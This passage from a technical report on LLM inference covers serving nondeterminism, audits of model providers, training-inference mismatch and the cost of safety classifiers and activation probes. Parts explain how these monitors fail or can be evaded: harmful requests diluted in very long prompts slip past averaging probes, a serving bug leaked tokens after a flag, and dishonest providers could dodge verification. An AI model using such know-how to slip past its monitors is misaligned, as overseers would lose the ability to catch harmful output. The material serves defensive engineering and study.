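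Other methods slow serving down less. Engines normally pick the fastest kernel for each batch, while their deterministic modes use one slow, safe kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels but fixes in advance the few values that the engine uses to choose between them. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal serving. However, the operator has to tune it for the expected traffic. When users sent long documents to Qwen3, the settings for chat took up to 4.2 times as long as the right ones. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed size, so the ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order.

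### When rounding changes benchmark scores

Small numerical differences rarely change a model's average score. Xin and colleagues sent the 1,319 school math problems in the GSM8K test to SGLang's normal mode at three levels of traffic. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text of the answer changed on 790 problems and the final result on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent, a range of about four problems. There is no reason to expect rounding to favor wrong answers, so the changes in each direction mostly canceled out.

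This works best for tests with many questions and short solutions. In long reasoning, one changed token near the beginning can change the rest of the solution. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) found that a reasoning model's accuracy could vary by up to 9 percent with the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. Changes are also less likely to cancel out in a test with few questions. The AIME, a math competition often used as a benchmark, has 30 problems a year, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.

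The argument also applies only to errors that are as likely to help as to hurt. If a provider uses too little precision or formats prompts incorrectly, most changes will be for the worse, and a longer test will only measure the loss more accurately.

### Comparing providers of the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early way to check whether a provider serves the model it advertises. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which two of them have the same character. If both sets come from the same model, an answer from the provider should be about as similar to the trusted answers as those are to each other. A gap too large to be chance means that the two systems behave differently. In the summer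 of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints for Llama models failed this test. (An endpoint is one provider's version of one model.)

Benchmark scores also differed between providers. In August 2025, the research firm Artificial Analysis ran the AIME 32 times on each of several services that offered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as Willison (2025) describes in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. The score of a model that solves about half the problems can easily change by nine points between single runs, but averaging 32 runs reduces this to less than two. The blogger ndurner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon Bedrock was about 10 points behind the best provider on this test and 6.3 points behind on a set of hard science questions, though those scores later improved.

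*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for the same model. The fastest produced 2,988 tokens per second and the slowest 248, and prices differed by a factor of three. AIME scores ranged from 41.5 to 51.0 percent and scores on a programming test from 80.5 to 86.2. The paper attributes the AIME gap to "Turbo" versions that run at 8 bits. It also mentions a 12.5-point gap on the AIME, which doesn't match its own table. A customer who chose by speed or price alone could therefore get a noticeably weaker version.

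The latest audit, *Forty Questions* (2026), sent 96 questions with one-word answers four times each to 104 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. The price of a single model there can vary thirtyfold. The audit could score 96 of the endpoints, covering 13 open models, and cost $7.20 in total.

It scored each endpoint in two ways. It compared the endpoint's answers with profiles of 94 known models to see how high the advertised model ranked, and it compared them with same-day answers from the model's other providers. The second check needs no trusted copy of the model, but it could miss a mistake that most providers share.

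### Moonshot's tests of other companies' services

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them. In 2025 it began testing other companies that serve Kimi. It competes with those companies, so it benefits if they look worse, but it has released most of the tests for others to run.

The early tests concentrated on tool calls, the structured requests by which a model asks other software to run a search or edit a file. Moonshot checks whether each call has a valid format and whether the provider's version calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. It combines agreement on the second point into a measure called F1. Suppose the official service calls a tool on 50 requests and the other provider on 40, with 35 in common. F1 is then

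2 × 35 / (50 + 40) = 78 percent

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some vendors of Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to the official version. A perfect match isn't realistic, because the tests sample at temperature 1.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for a later model, K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls, and the provider Fireworks made 1,703, about 13 percent fewer. All of them had a valid format, so an application on Fireworks would have received no errors, but the model would have used its tools less often.

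Moonshot released a broader set of tests with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Its post *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains what each one is meant to catch:

- A preliminary check makes sure that the provider enforces the right settings, such as temperature.
- OCRBench takes five minutes and shows whether image input works at all.
- MMMU Pro uses more varied images to find errors in how the provider prepares them.
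- AIME 2025 requires long answers, which can reveal KV cache bugs and damage from quantization that short tests miss.
- The tool-call test checks format and F1, because one bad call can derail an agent's later steps.
- SWE-Bench has the model complete whole programming tasks. Moonshot hasn't released its version of this test.

The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. That is reasonable before a provider launches a model, but too slow to repeat after every change to the software.

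### What causes the differences

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes from a sample of hosted open models that customers need to know more about a service than which model it runs. Providers differ in precision, context limits and added safety filters, among other things. The table lists the main causes of different answers.

| Cause | What the provider does | Example |
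|---|---|---|
| Precision | Stores weights or the KV cache in fewer bits | 8-bit "Turbo" versions of gpt-oss-120b |
| Chat template | Puts different markers or standing instructions around the user's text | Older Llama template at Cerebras and DeepInfra |
| Sampling settings | Uses or allows a temperature or top-p that the developer advises against | Odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Truncated context | Accepts less text than the model can handle, so part of a long conversation gets lost | Different context limits for the same open model |
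| Bugs | Runs faulty software | First attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM |

Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings explained many of the anomalies users reported with K2 Thinking, so its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons.

A provider can get bad results without cutting corners. In one round of tests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls with no format errors. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the same model on vLLM with the standard setup and found its tool calling "broken". The causes were chat template problems and ordinary bugs. A small provider that installed vLLM without running such a test would have sold the broken version without knowing.

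### Safety tests may describe a different system

A published evaluation covers one set of weights on one serving system with one set of instructions. Customers may use the same weights on another system, and some differences between the systems affect safety. For example, quantization can weaken a model's refusals, as an earlier section described.

The direct evidence is limited but worrying. In ndurner's security evaluations, gpt-oss-20b's scores sometimes differed by 10 or more points between an RTX 5090 running Hugging Face's Transformers library and an H100 running vLLM. This was one person's test, and both the chip and the software changed, so we can't tell which caused the difference. In a more controlled comparison, Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at 16 bits in both Transformers and vLLM. The outputs differed about as much as when they reduced the precision of vLLM's KV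 cache to 8 bits. With two smaller models, the two programs agreed closely.

Some providers also add instructions that the customer can't see. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the number of prompt tokens that nine OpenRouter endpoints reported with the number it had sent. Five endpoints reported extra tokens, which suggests a hidden system prompt. An evaluator who tested the bare model would have missed any effect of those instructions. The same five endpoints failed Gao and colleagues' test, so failing it doesn't prove that a provider has swapped the model. Anyone who relies on a safety result should repeat at least part of the test on the endpoint they plan to use.

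### When the trainer and the serving engine disagree

Rounding does more damage in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes many answers, a program grades them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the tokens in good answers more likely. Developers generate the answers with a fast engine such as vLLM and train the model with separate software. Both load the same weights but use different kernels, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, while the training method assumes these probabilities match.

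*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested how much harm this mismatch does by itself. It compared ordinary vLLM with an engine whose probabilities matched the trainer's exactly. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its average training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 and its AIME score from 0.29 to 0.07. The matched run kept improving, reaching an average reward of 0.75 and an AIME score of 0.53.

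The average mismatch was small in these experiments, but for a few tokens one system's probability was up to 2.7 times the other's. In another experiment, with a smaller model, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps. A standard measure of how much the model had changed stayed almost flat during that time, so a developer watching only that measure would have noticed the problem late.

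The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. A tiny rounding difference can make the router send a token to a different expert, and the two systems then do quite different calculations for that token.

The usual correction multiplies each token's effect on the weights by p/q, where p is the trainer's probability for the token and q is the serving engine's. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the engine gave it 0.2, the token counts 1.5 times as much. But if the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.002 respectively, it counts 50 times as much and may dominate the update. Developers therefore cap the ratio, which makes training more stable but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected.

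Engineers can also reduce the mismatch itself. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists batch-invariant kernels and training in a 16-bit format with finer rounding as ways to do this. It also advises sending the trainer the original tokens instead of text, because converting the text back can produce different tokens.

Xin and colleagues removed the mismatch by using the same fixed kernels in both systems. In their test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ordinary run's AIME score fell from 29.2 to 8.5 percent as training collapsed. The matched run stayed stable but took 18 percent more time per token. Thinking Machines Lab had earlier found that either exact matching or the p/q correction prevented a collapse, so developers don't always need to accept the slowdown from determinism.

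### How a customer can check a provider

A customer can't reliably check a provider by running the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and comparing answers, because the answers can differ even when the provider runs the model correctly. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, accounts for this by measuring how large each difference is.

The method relies on how engines such as vLLM sample tokens. The engine adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, which gives each token the right probability of being chosen. A customer who knows the seed can reproduce those random numbers. They then feed the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model, which computes its own scores for every position in one prefill pass.

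Suppose the temperature is 1 and there are three candidates for the next token.

| Token | Score from the trusted copy | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| New | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Far | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The provider should have returned "New". If it returned "Queens" instead, the customer records 0.3, the difference between the two totals. If the tokens match, the customer records zero. More than 98 percent of tokens match between correct systems, and when tokens don't match because of rounding, the difference is usually small. The customer averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with the average for systems known to be correct.

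The next table shows how well this worked for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models in the study. A value of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The values cover only settings that would wrongly flag an honest provider less than 1 percent of the time.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
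| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline figure, a value above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, has no such limit on false accusations. Even so, 10,000 tokens cost only a few cents at typical prices. The method missed the small change in temperature because the honest systems in the comparison used different GPUs, which widened the normal range. A simpler measure, the average improbability of the provider's tokens under the trusted copy, did detect the change. But a provider can evade that measure by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper model, which didn't work against Token-DiFR.

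In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, which needs no seed. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. An older chat template probably explained much of the difference at Cerebras and DeepInfra, so their results weren't evidence of a worse model.

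A dishonest provider could pass this check by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero. Customers can check ordinary traffic only if the provider accepts their seeds and discloses how it samples. Karvonen and colleagues hadn't tested the method with speculative decoding, which many services use. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger guarantees, but one system they cite needs about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

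Token-DiFR also requires the model's weights, so customers of closed models can't use it. They can only compare a reseller's answers with the official service's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. At one of them, the answers from both GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from the official ones on math and science questions. According to the paper, passing such a test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

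## Anthropic's classifiers: running safety checks while a model answers

Providers also run checks on the text that passes through their systems. Anthropic uses extra models, called classifiers, to look for requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it blocks what they flag. These classifiers need chips too, and they can delay every answer, even though almost none of the traffic involves weapons.

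*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version and what makes such a safeguard practical. The classifiers must work without adding too much computation, let the first token arrive promptly and the answer keep streaming, and rarely flag harmless requests. They are named after a written set of rules, the constitution, which lists allowed topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes training examples from these rules, so Anthropic can cover a new danger by adding a rule and retraining the classifiers.

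### Where the checks sit

The first version had two classifiers, each a fine-tuned language model. The input classifier processes the whole prompt and outputs its classification as the next token, so it adds roughly one prefill pass through a smaller model.

Checking the output is harder, because most of the answer doesn't exist yet when the service sends the first words. After every token, Anthropic's output classifier estimates from the part written so far whether the whole answer will be harmful. It caches its work on earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to reprocess the answer each time. If the score crosses a threshold, the service stops the answer. Waiting to check the complete text would delay a 500-token answer by about 12 seconds on the fully loaded H100 in the first section, where each user gets 42 tokens per second.

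In a streaming check, one high score ends the answer, even if the next sentence would have shown that it was harmless. The service also can't take back text already on the user's screen, so the serving code has to stop the answer as soon as the classifier flags it. In an early test, a bug in that code let people receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag.

### What the first version cost

Sharma and colleagues report that the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of inference. A company that served its models on 1,000 GPUs would need about 237 more. The classifiers also raised the share of refused requests in Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. This estimate is fairly rough because it is based on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations.

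The 2025 paper described these costs as compatible with deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, later said the costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

They first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers can't be judged alone. For example, "heat it gently for an hour" may come from a soup recipe. The exchange classifier checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes. It used about 50 percent more compute than the original pair because it ran a larger model on the answers than the old output classifier did.

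### A cheap check before the expensive one

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. It screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The expected cost is

cost per exchange = cost of first check + share sent on × cost of second check

Suppose the larger classifier costs $3 per 1,000 exchanges and the smaller one $1. Running the larger one on a million exchanges costs $3,000. If the smaller one screens them all and sends on 10 percent, the total is

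$1,000 + 10% × $3,000 = $1,300

These proportions match Anthropic's system, in which the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed about 10 percent of traffic to it. The first classifier makes up 77 percent of the bill. Halving the share of traffic passed to the second would save $150, while making the first almost free would save nearly $1,000.

The design also reduces the harm from false alarms at the first stage, because a flag there leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Engineers can therefore set the threshold low without annoying many users.

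The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. But Anthropic had already achieved a threefold reduction in the larger classifier's compute by building it on a newer model and optimizing the software that ran it. The two-stage design accounts for only the remaining factor of 1.8, so ordinary inference engineering probably contributed at least as much as the new architecture.

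### Probes

A probe is a very small classifier that works on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the serving engine already computes to generate the answer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the text is harmful.

If one layer's activation has 8,192 numbers, the probe needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations per token. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations for the same token, more than eight million times as many. A probe that reads all 80 layers of the model still needs only 1.3 million operations per token.

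Training a probe for streaming takes care because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would teach the probe to give that paragraph a 50 percent chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens to which the probe assigns the highest probability of harm, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

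They also average the scores over 16 tokens. If one token scores +8 by accident and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.4 and the answer continues. In live use, they replace this with a running average, which needs only one stored number per conversation.

In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The engine then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination is more accurate than either one. The probe alone wouldn't be a good replacement for the classifier, partly because it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

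With a nearly free first check, the $1,300 in the example falls to $165, about an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same saving.

| System | Cost relative to the original pair | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

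Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the final system adds about 1 percent extra computation. This agrees with the table, since 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent. The 1 percent applies to traffic for Claude Opus 4, a large model that takes a lot of computation to run. On a model that needed a fifth as much computation, the same check would add about 5 percent.

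The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during the month ending January 1, 2026. The system scored real requests, but its verdicts didn't affect users. Anthropic describes the result as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. The table shows a smaller drop, because it lists the older pair at 0.073 percent, and the final system's refusal rate was slightly higher than those of the two versions before it. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the difference between 0.38 and 0.073. The final system would have refused about one request in 2,000, and some of those requests were presumably harmful.

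### What went wrong with long prompts

Google DeepMind developed probes for Gemini to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones. The usual designs failed almost completely on the long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens in the harmless set.

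The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +4 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 150 tokens, the average is +2.3 and the probe flags it. If someone puts the same request into 900,000 tokens of code, the average is about −1 and the probe misses it.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scored too high, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59 percent chance of containing at least one such token. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

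| How the probe combines scores | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned importance (attention probe) | 88% | 0% |
| Highest single tokens (three versions) | 0–0.4% | 8–82% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The last row shows that training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. At 16 bits per number, a million-token prompt produces about 16 gigabytes of activations from a single layer 8,192 numbers wide. The full training set didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out.

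The selected probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts but 6.7 percent of harmless questions about cybersecurity, so security professionals would trigger false alarms far more often than other users. Kramár and colleagues knowingly accepted this when they set the thresholds. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a security question as less bad than a missed attack.

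The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to check each prompt. Like Anthropic, the team tried a two-stage check, but theirs uses the probe's result when a prompt is clearly harmful or clearly harmless and sends only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt and made slightly fewer errors, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The published study covers only checks on prompts, which don't have to keep up with a streaming answer.

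### Why serving engines hide activations

Probes need little arithmetic, but an engine such as vLLM makes the activations hard to access. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes several obstacles encountered while building a probe library for the company Wrynx.

Continuous batching mixes many users' tokens in one table of numbers. In one pass, the first 480 rows might belong to Ann's prompt and row 481 to Ben's answer. In the next pass, Ann's prompt has been processed and her answer takes only one row, so Ben's token moves to row 2. The probe software has to work out whose row is whose in every pass, or it may stop the wrong person's answer.

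CUDA graphs cause a different problem. To save time, the engine records the kernels for a pass once, and the GPU then replays the recording without new instructions from the computer's main processor. Research tools usually read activations with hooks, pieces of Python code that run on the main processor each time a layer finishes, but hooks don't run during a replay.

Some of the values also no longer exist in the expected form. vLLM's Llama code postpones one addition until the next layer, so a simple hook captures only part of the activation and gives the probe wrong numbers without any error message. FlashAttention discards the attention scores as soon as it has used them, so a probe that needs them requires a modified kernel.

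Stopping an answer also takes time. vLLM schedules a whole pass before it checks for cancelled requests, so Khatri expects at least one extra token after a probe flags an answer. If the engine waits for the probe's result, every user in the batch is delayed. On the H100 from the first section, a 10-millisecond wait per pass would slow each of the 15 users' answers from 42 tokens per second to 29. Khatri's library can also run a probe in the background, which avoids the delay but lets more text out before a stop. Khatri measured the library's overhead only with a small model on a laptop, so the overhead on a busy GPU is unknown.

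A careless workaround can slow the model considerably. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) reports that a first attempt to measure inside the model on every pass cut throughput by 52.8 percent. After a redesign, measuring one of 28 layers cut it by 0.94 percent. The paper also describes errors that don't cause a crash, such as a counter kept outside the GPU that would stop when the engine recorded its graph. The totals would keep growing, so every average would be too high.

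### Tools for reading activations

Researchers have long used TransformerLens and NNsight for experiments, since both let them read or change almost any value inside a model with a few lines of Python. Neither was originally built to serve many users.

The UK AI Security Institute released *vLLM-Lens* in April 2026, mainly for research on very large open models. It adds hooks to vLLM, uses the engine's own records to find each request's rows, and works across many GPUs. In a test that saved one layer's activations for 1,000 answers from a 30-billion-parameter model, it was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers library, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The vLLM-Lens developers ran the test on the cluster they had tuned it for, and they found that an upcoming version of NNsight matched its speed on one GPU but not on four.

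vLLM-Lens was still about 20 percent slower than plain vLLM. Researchers can easily accept that, but it is nearly as much as the classifiers of 2025 added.

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) gets closer to what a live service needs by compiling the probe into the recorded CUDA graph, so no Python runs between kernels. Changing one layer's activations lengthened the gap between tokens by 1.2 percent, compared with 154 percent for NNsight and 443 percent for TransformerLens. Across nine applications and four models, throughput fell by an average of 1.84 percent. An operator can also switch a probe on or off in microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM to do so took 28 seconds for a small model.

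These comparisons come from the developers of the competing tools, and the results depend heavily on the test. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), which introduces a tool called DMI-Lib, found that NNsight added an average overhead of 39 percent when it read a few predefined values and 62 percent when it read many, while DMI-Lib added almost none.

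vLLM now has a built-in way to save activations, but its developers made it for training drafters such as EAGLE-3. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the new feature sets up a fake draft model that stores the activations in its own KV cache instead of drafting anything. As ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* points out, it saves them only for the prompt. An operator could build a check on prompts from this, like Google's, but not one that follows the answer.

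### Is expertise or cost the obstacle?

One view is that companies leave out good safeguards because too few people can build them into a fast serving system. Anthropic's work partly supports this. The classifiers needed little extra compute only after much engineering, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* credits 14 of its 29 authors with work on infrastructure. The public tools also still take effort to use. Khatri's vLLM support is experimental, works with one minor version of the engine, and requires the operator to turn CUDA graphs off. *vLLM-Lens* reports that vLLM's plug-in system is poorly documented and that coding agents struggle to understand the engine's internals.

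The opposing view is that falling costs have made this a minor problem. A company that doesn't want to modify its engine can run a text classifier next to it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, is a classifier with public weights that returns a verdict, a category and a confidence score. An application can block the clear cases and send doubtful ones to a larger classifier or a person. This two-stage check doesn't need access to activations.

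For text classifiers, the second view is mostly right. A small provider can install one with ordinary engineering skills, and the main question is whether the provider will pay for the extra computation. Probes that follow a streaming answer need much less computation, but they require someone who understands the engine, so the safeguard that needs the least computation is the hardest for a small provider to adopt. This doesn't show that any particular company gave up a safeguard for lack of engineers. A provider may also skip one because no customer asks for it.

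Operators also have to retest a probe, and perhaps retrain it, whenever they update the model or change the prompt template. Each probe works with the activations of a particular model, and Khatri warns that either change can make it less accurate. Retesting also makes sense after quantization, which changes the activations.

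## How scarce inference engineers are, and why

A small provider can rent GPUs and install vLLM in an afternoon, but it may struggle to hire someone who can add a probe to the engine or trace a corrupted cache. Companies that sell inference often say such people are rare. If they are right, we would expect employers to pay inference engineers more than similar engineers, take a long time to fill jobs, have more openings than candidates, and sometimes delay projects for lack of staff.

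Of the evidence on how scarce inference engineers are, only the evidence on pay is reasonably good. Official statistics have no separate category for the job, and private rankings use job titles that are too broad. According to Turing Post, LinkedIn's 2026 list of fast-growing jobs puts "AI Engineer" first, but that title also covers people who build products on AI models without running the models themselves.

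### Estimates of the workforce

Kiely guesses that "perhaps a few hundred" people in the world were doing this work on November 30, 2022, the day ChatGPT came out. Kiely gives no source for the number, and Baseten gains customers when companies think they can't hire inference engineers themselves.

*What is inference engineering?* (Pixel Pioneers, 2026) suggests that perhaps a few thousand people do this work for closed models. It reposts an article by the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who interviewed Kiely for it, so the two guesses may not be independent. Comparing the guesses also doesn't show how fast the workforce grew, because Kiely's covers everyone in the field in 2022 and Orosz's covers only the developers of closed models.

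Vacancies are just as hard to count. Modelplane's *An Open Field Guide to Inference Engineering* cites Chris Zeoli, who found about 58 open inference roles on public careers boards in August 2026. The count probably misses many openings, because the job has no settled title, so a search for "inference engineer" can miss relevant posts, and a company may hire several people through one advertisement. If 3,000 people do the work, 58 roles is only one opening for every 52 of them, but the likely undercount makes that ratio weak evidence against a shortage.

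### What employers pay and ask for

Employers' advertisements are better evidence. Anthropic's *Staff + Senior Software Engineer, Inference* (2026) is for the team that routes requests and manages the fleet, and its *Performance Engineer, Inference Engine* is for developing the serving engine. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Model Inference* covers similar work. Runpod's *ML Systems Engineer, Inference* comes from a much smaller company that rents out GPUs and serves models. The table also includes OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Monetization ML Infrastructure* (2026), an infrastructure job outside the company's inference team, for comparison.

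| Job | Annual pay before equity | Inference experience |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, inference | $320,000–$485,000 | Preferred |
| Anthropic, inference engine | $350,000–$850,000 | Must understand how inference uses the hardware; engine experience preferred |
| OpenAI, model inference | $266,000–$500,000 | Must have a sense of how to speed up models; can learn the GPU software on the job |
| OpenAI, monetization infrastructure | $293,000–$441,000 | Not an inference job |
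| Runpod, inference | $150,000–$220,000 | Deep experience with vLLM, SGLang or a similar engine required |

These salaries are very high, but OpenAI pays about as much for the job outside inference. The midpoints of its two ranges are $383,000 and $367,000, a difference of 4 percent. A copy of the inference advertisement on another site gives the range as $295,000 to $555,000, so a difference this small means little. High pay at these companies therefore isn't evidence of a shortage specific to inference.

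Anthropic's maximum pay for engine developers is a stronger sign of scarcity: at $850,000, it is 75 percent above the maximum for the company's more general inference job. The range may cover several levels of seniority, but the gap suggests that people who can work on the engine itself are harder to find than people who can run the systems around it.

Runpod's top salary is $100,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's range, yet Runpod requires experience that Anthropic only prefers. Location may explain part of the pay gap, since Runpod hires remotely across the United States and Anthropic's jobs are in San Francisco, New York and Seattle. A large laboratory can also hire a good distributed-systems engineer and teach inference on the job, whereas a small company needs someone who already knows it.

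Public pay figures that cover chip design are older. R&D World published ranges from November 2024, based on more than 500 US organizations. Senior performance engineers earned $180,000 to $340,000, and people in GPU architecture earned $175,000 to $315,000. The ranges don't separate inference from training.

The advertisements give little evidence of how long posts stay empty. Anthropic advertised nearly the same inference job in March and again in June, and was still updating the later listing in late August. The minimum salary rose from $300,000 in the March version, *Staff / Senior Software Engineer, Inference* (2026), to $320,000 in the June one, less than three months later. The repeated advertising might mean that Anthropic couldn't find enough people, but a fast-growing company that hires continuously would also keep an advertisement open.

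The size of the largest GPU fleets explains much of what companies are willing to pay inference engineers. At $2 per hour, one GPU costs $17,520 per year, so an engineer who makes a fleet 10 percent more efficient adds about $1,750 of value per year for each GPU in it.

| GPUs | Cost per year | Value of a 10 percent saving |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $880,000 | $88,000 |
| 230 | $4 million | $403,000 |
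| 1,000 | $17.5 million | $1.75 million |
| 10,000 | $175 million | $17.5 million |

The midpoint of Anthropic's salary range for the general job is $402,500, so an engineer at that salary pays for themselves at a company with about 230 GPUs. A company with 10,000 GPUs could pay several times as much and still save money overall. It wouldn't have to pay that much if plenty of people could do the work, so some scarcity is likely. But the same engineers could also earn high salaries elsewhere in AI, and we can't tell from pay alone how much is due to scarcity and how much to those other options.

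### A survey of 200 practitioners

The best survey of companies that run inference doesn't show a staff shortage, though it may not have included a question about staffing. Akamai's *The State of AI Inference 2026* (2026) reports the answers of 200 people who influence or make decisions about running AI in their organizations. Akamai, which sells inference on servers close to users, designed the survey with the research agency Adience in March 2026. Fairwinds' *Your Peers Are Struggling With LLM Inference on Kubernetes Too* contains the transcript of a talk about the survey at KubeCon, a conference for Kubernetes users, in November 2026. The speakers came from Akamai and from Fairwinds, which manages Kubernetes systems for other companies.

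About two-thirds of the respondents were engineers. They worked in the United States (35 percent), the United Kingdom (25 percent), the rest of Europe (23 percent) and Canada (18 percent), and about half were at companies with 100 to 499 employees. Akamai asked them for the single biggest reason AI hadn't scaled further in their business.

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Integration complexity | 21% |
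| Infrastructure limitations | 19% |
| Security or compliance risk | 16% |
| Data quality or availability | 15% |
| Unclear return on investment | 6% |

These answers add up to 77 percent, and Akamai doesn't list the others, so a lack of staff could be among the remaining 23 percent. It could also explain some of the published answers, since integration seems more complex to a team that has never done it. Asked separately about running inference closer to users, 19 percent named immature tools and platforms as the main obstacle, though an experienced team might have managed with the same tools.

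The sample may also hide a shortage. Every organization in it already had AI in production, so the survey left out any company that gave up because it couldn't hire. Some respondents had no generative AI in production, only older kinds of models, such as recommendation systems, which are much easier to serve. Even with a random sample of 200, a figure like 21 percent could be off by about six points either way, so the order of the top answers isn't certain.

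The talk also cited Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs. In the Kubernetes clusters it analyzed, average GPU utilization was only 5 percent. A shortage of people who can tune serving systems could explain this, but so could companies reserving GPUs and leaving them idle between jobs.

### Companies bought for their staff

In May 2026, the Dutch cloud company Nebius agreed to buy Eigen AI, a startup with 20 employees, for about $643 million in cash and shares, according to Bloomberg's *Cloud Provider Nebius Agrees to Buy AI Startup for $643 Million* (2026). That is about $32 million per employee. Tech.eu's *Nebius buys US AI inference startup Eigen AI in $643M deal* (2026) reports that Nebius called the team "elite inference research talent".

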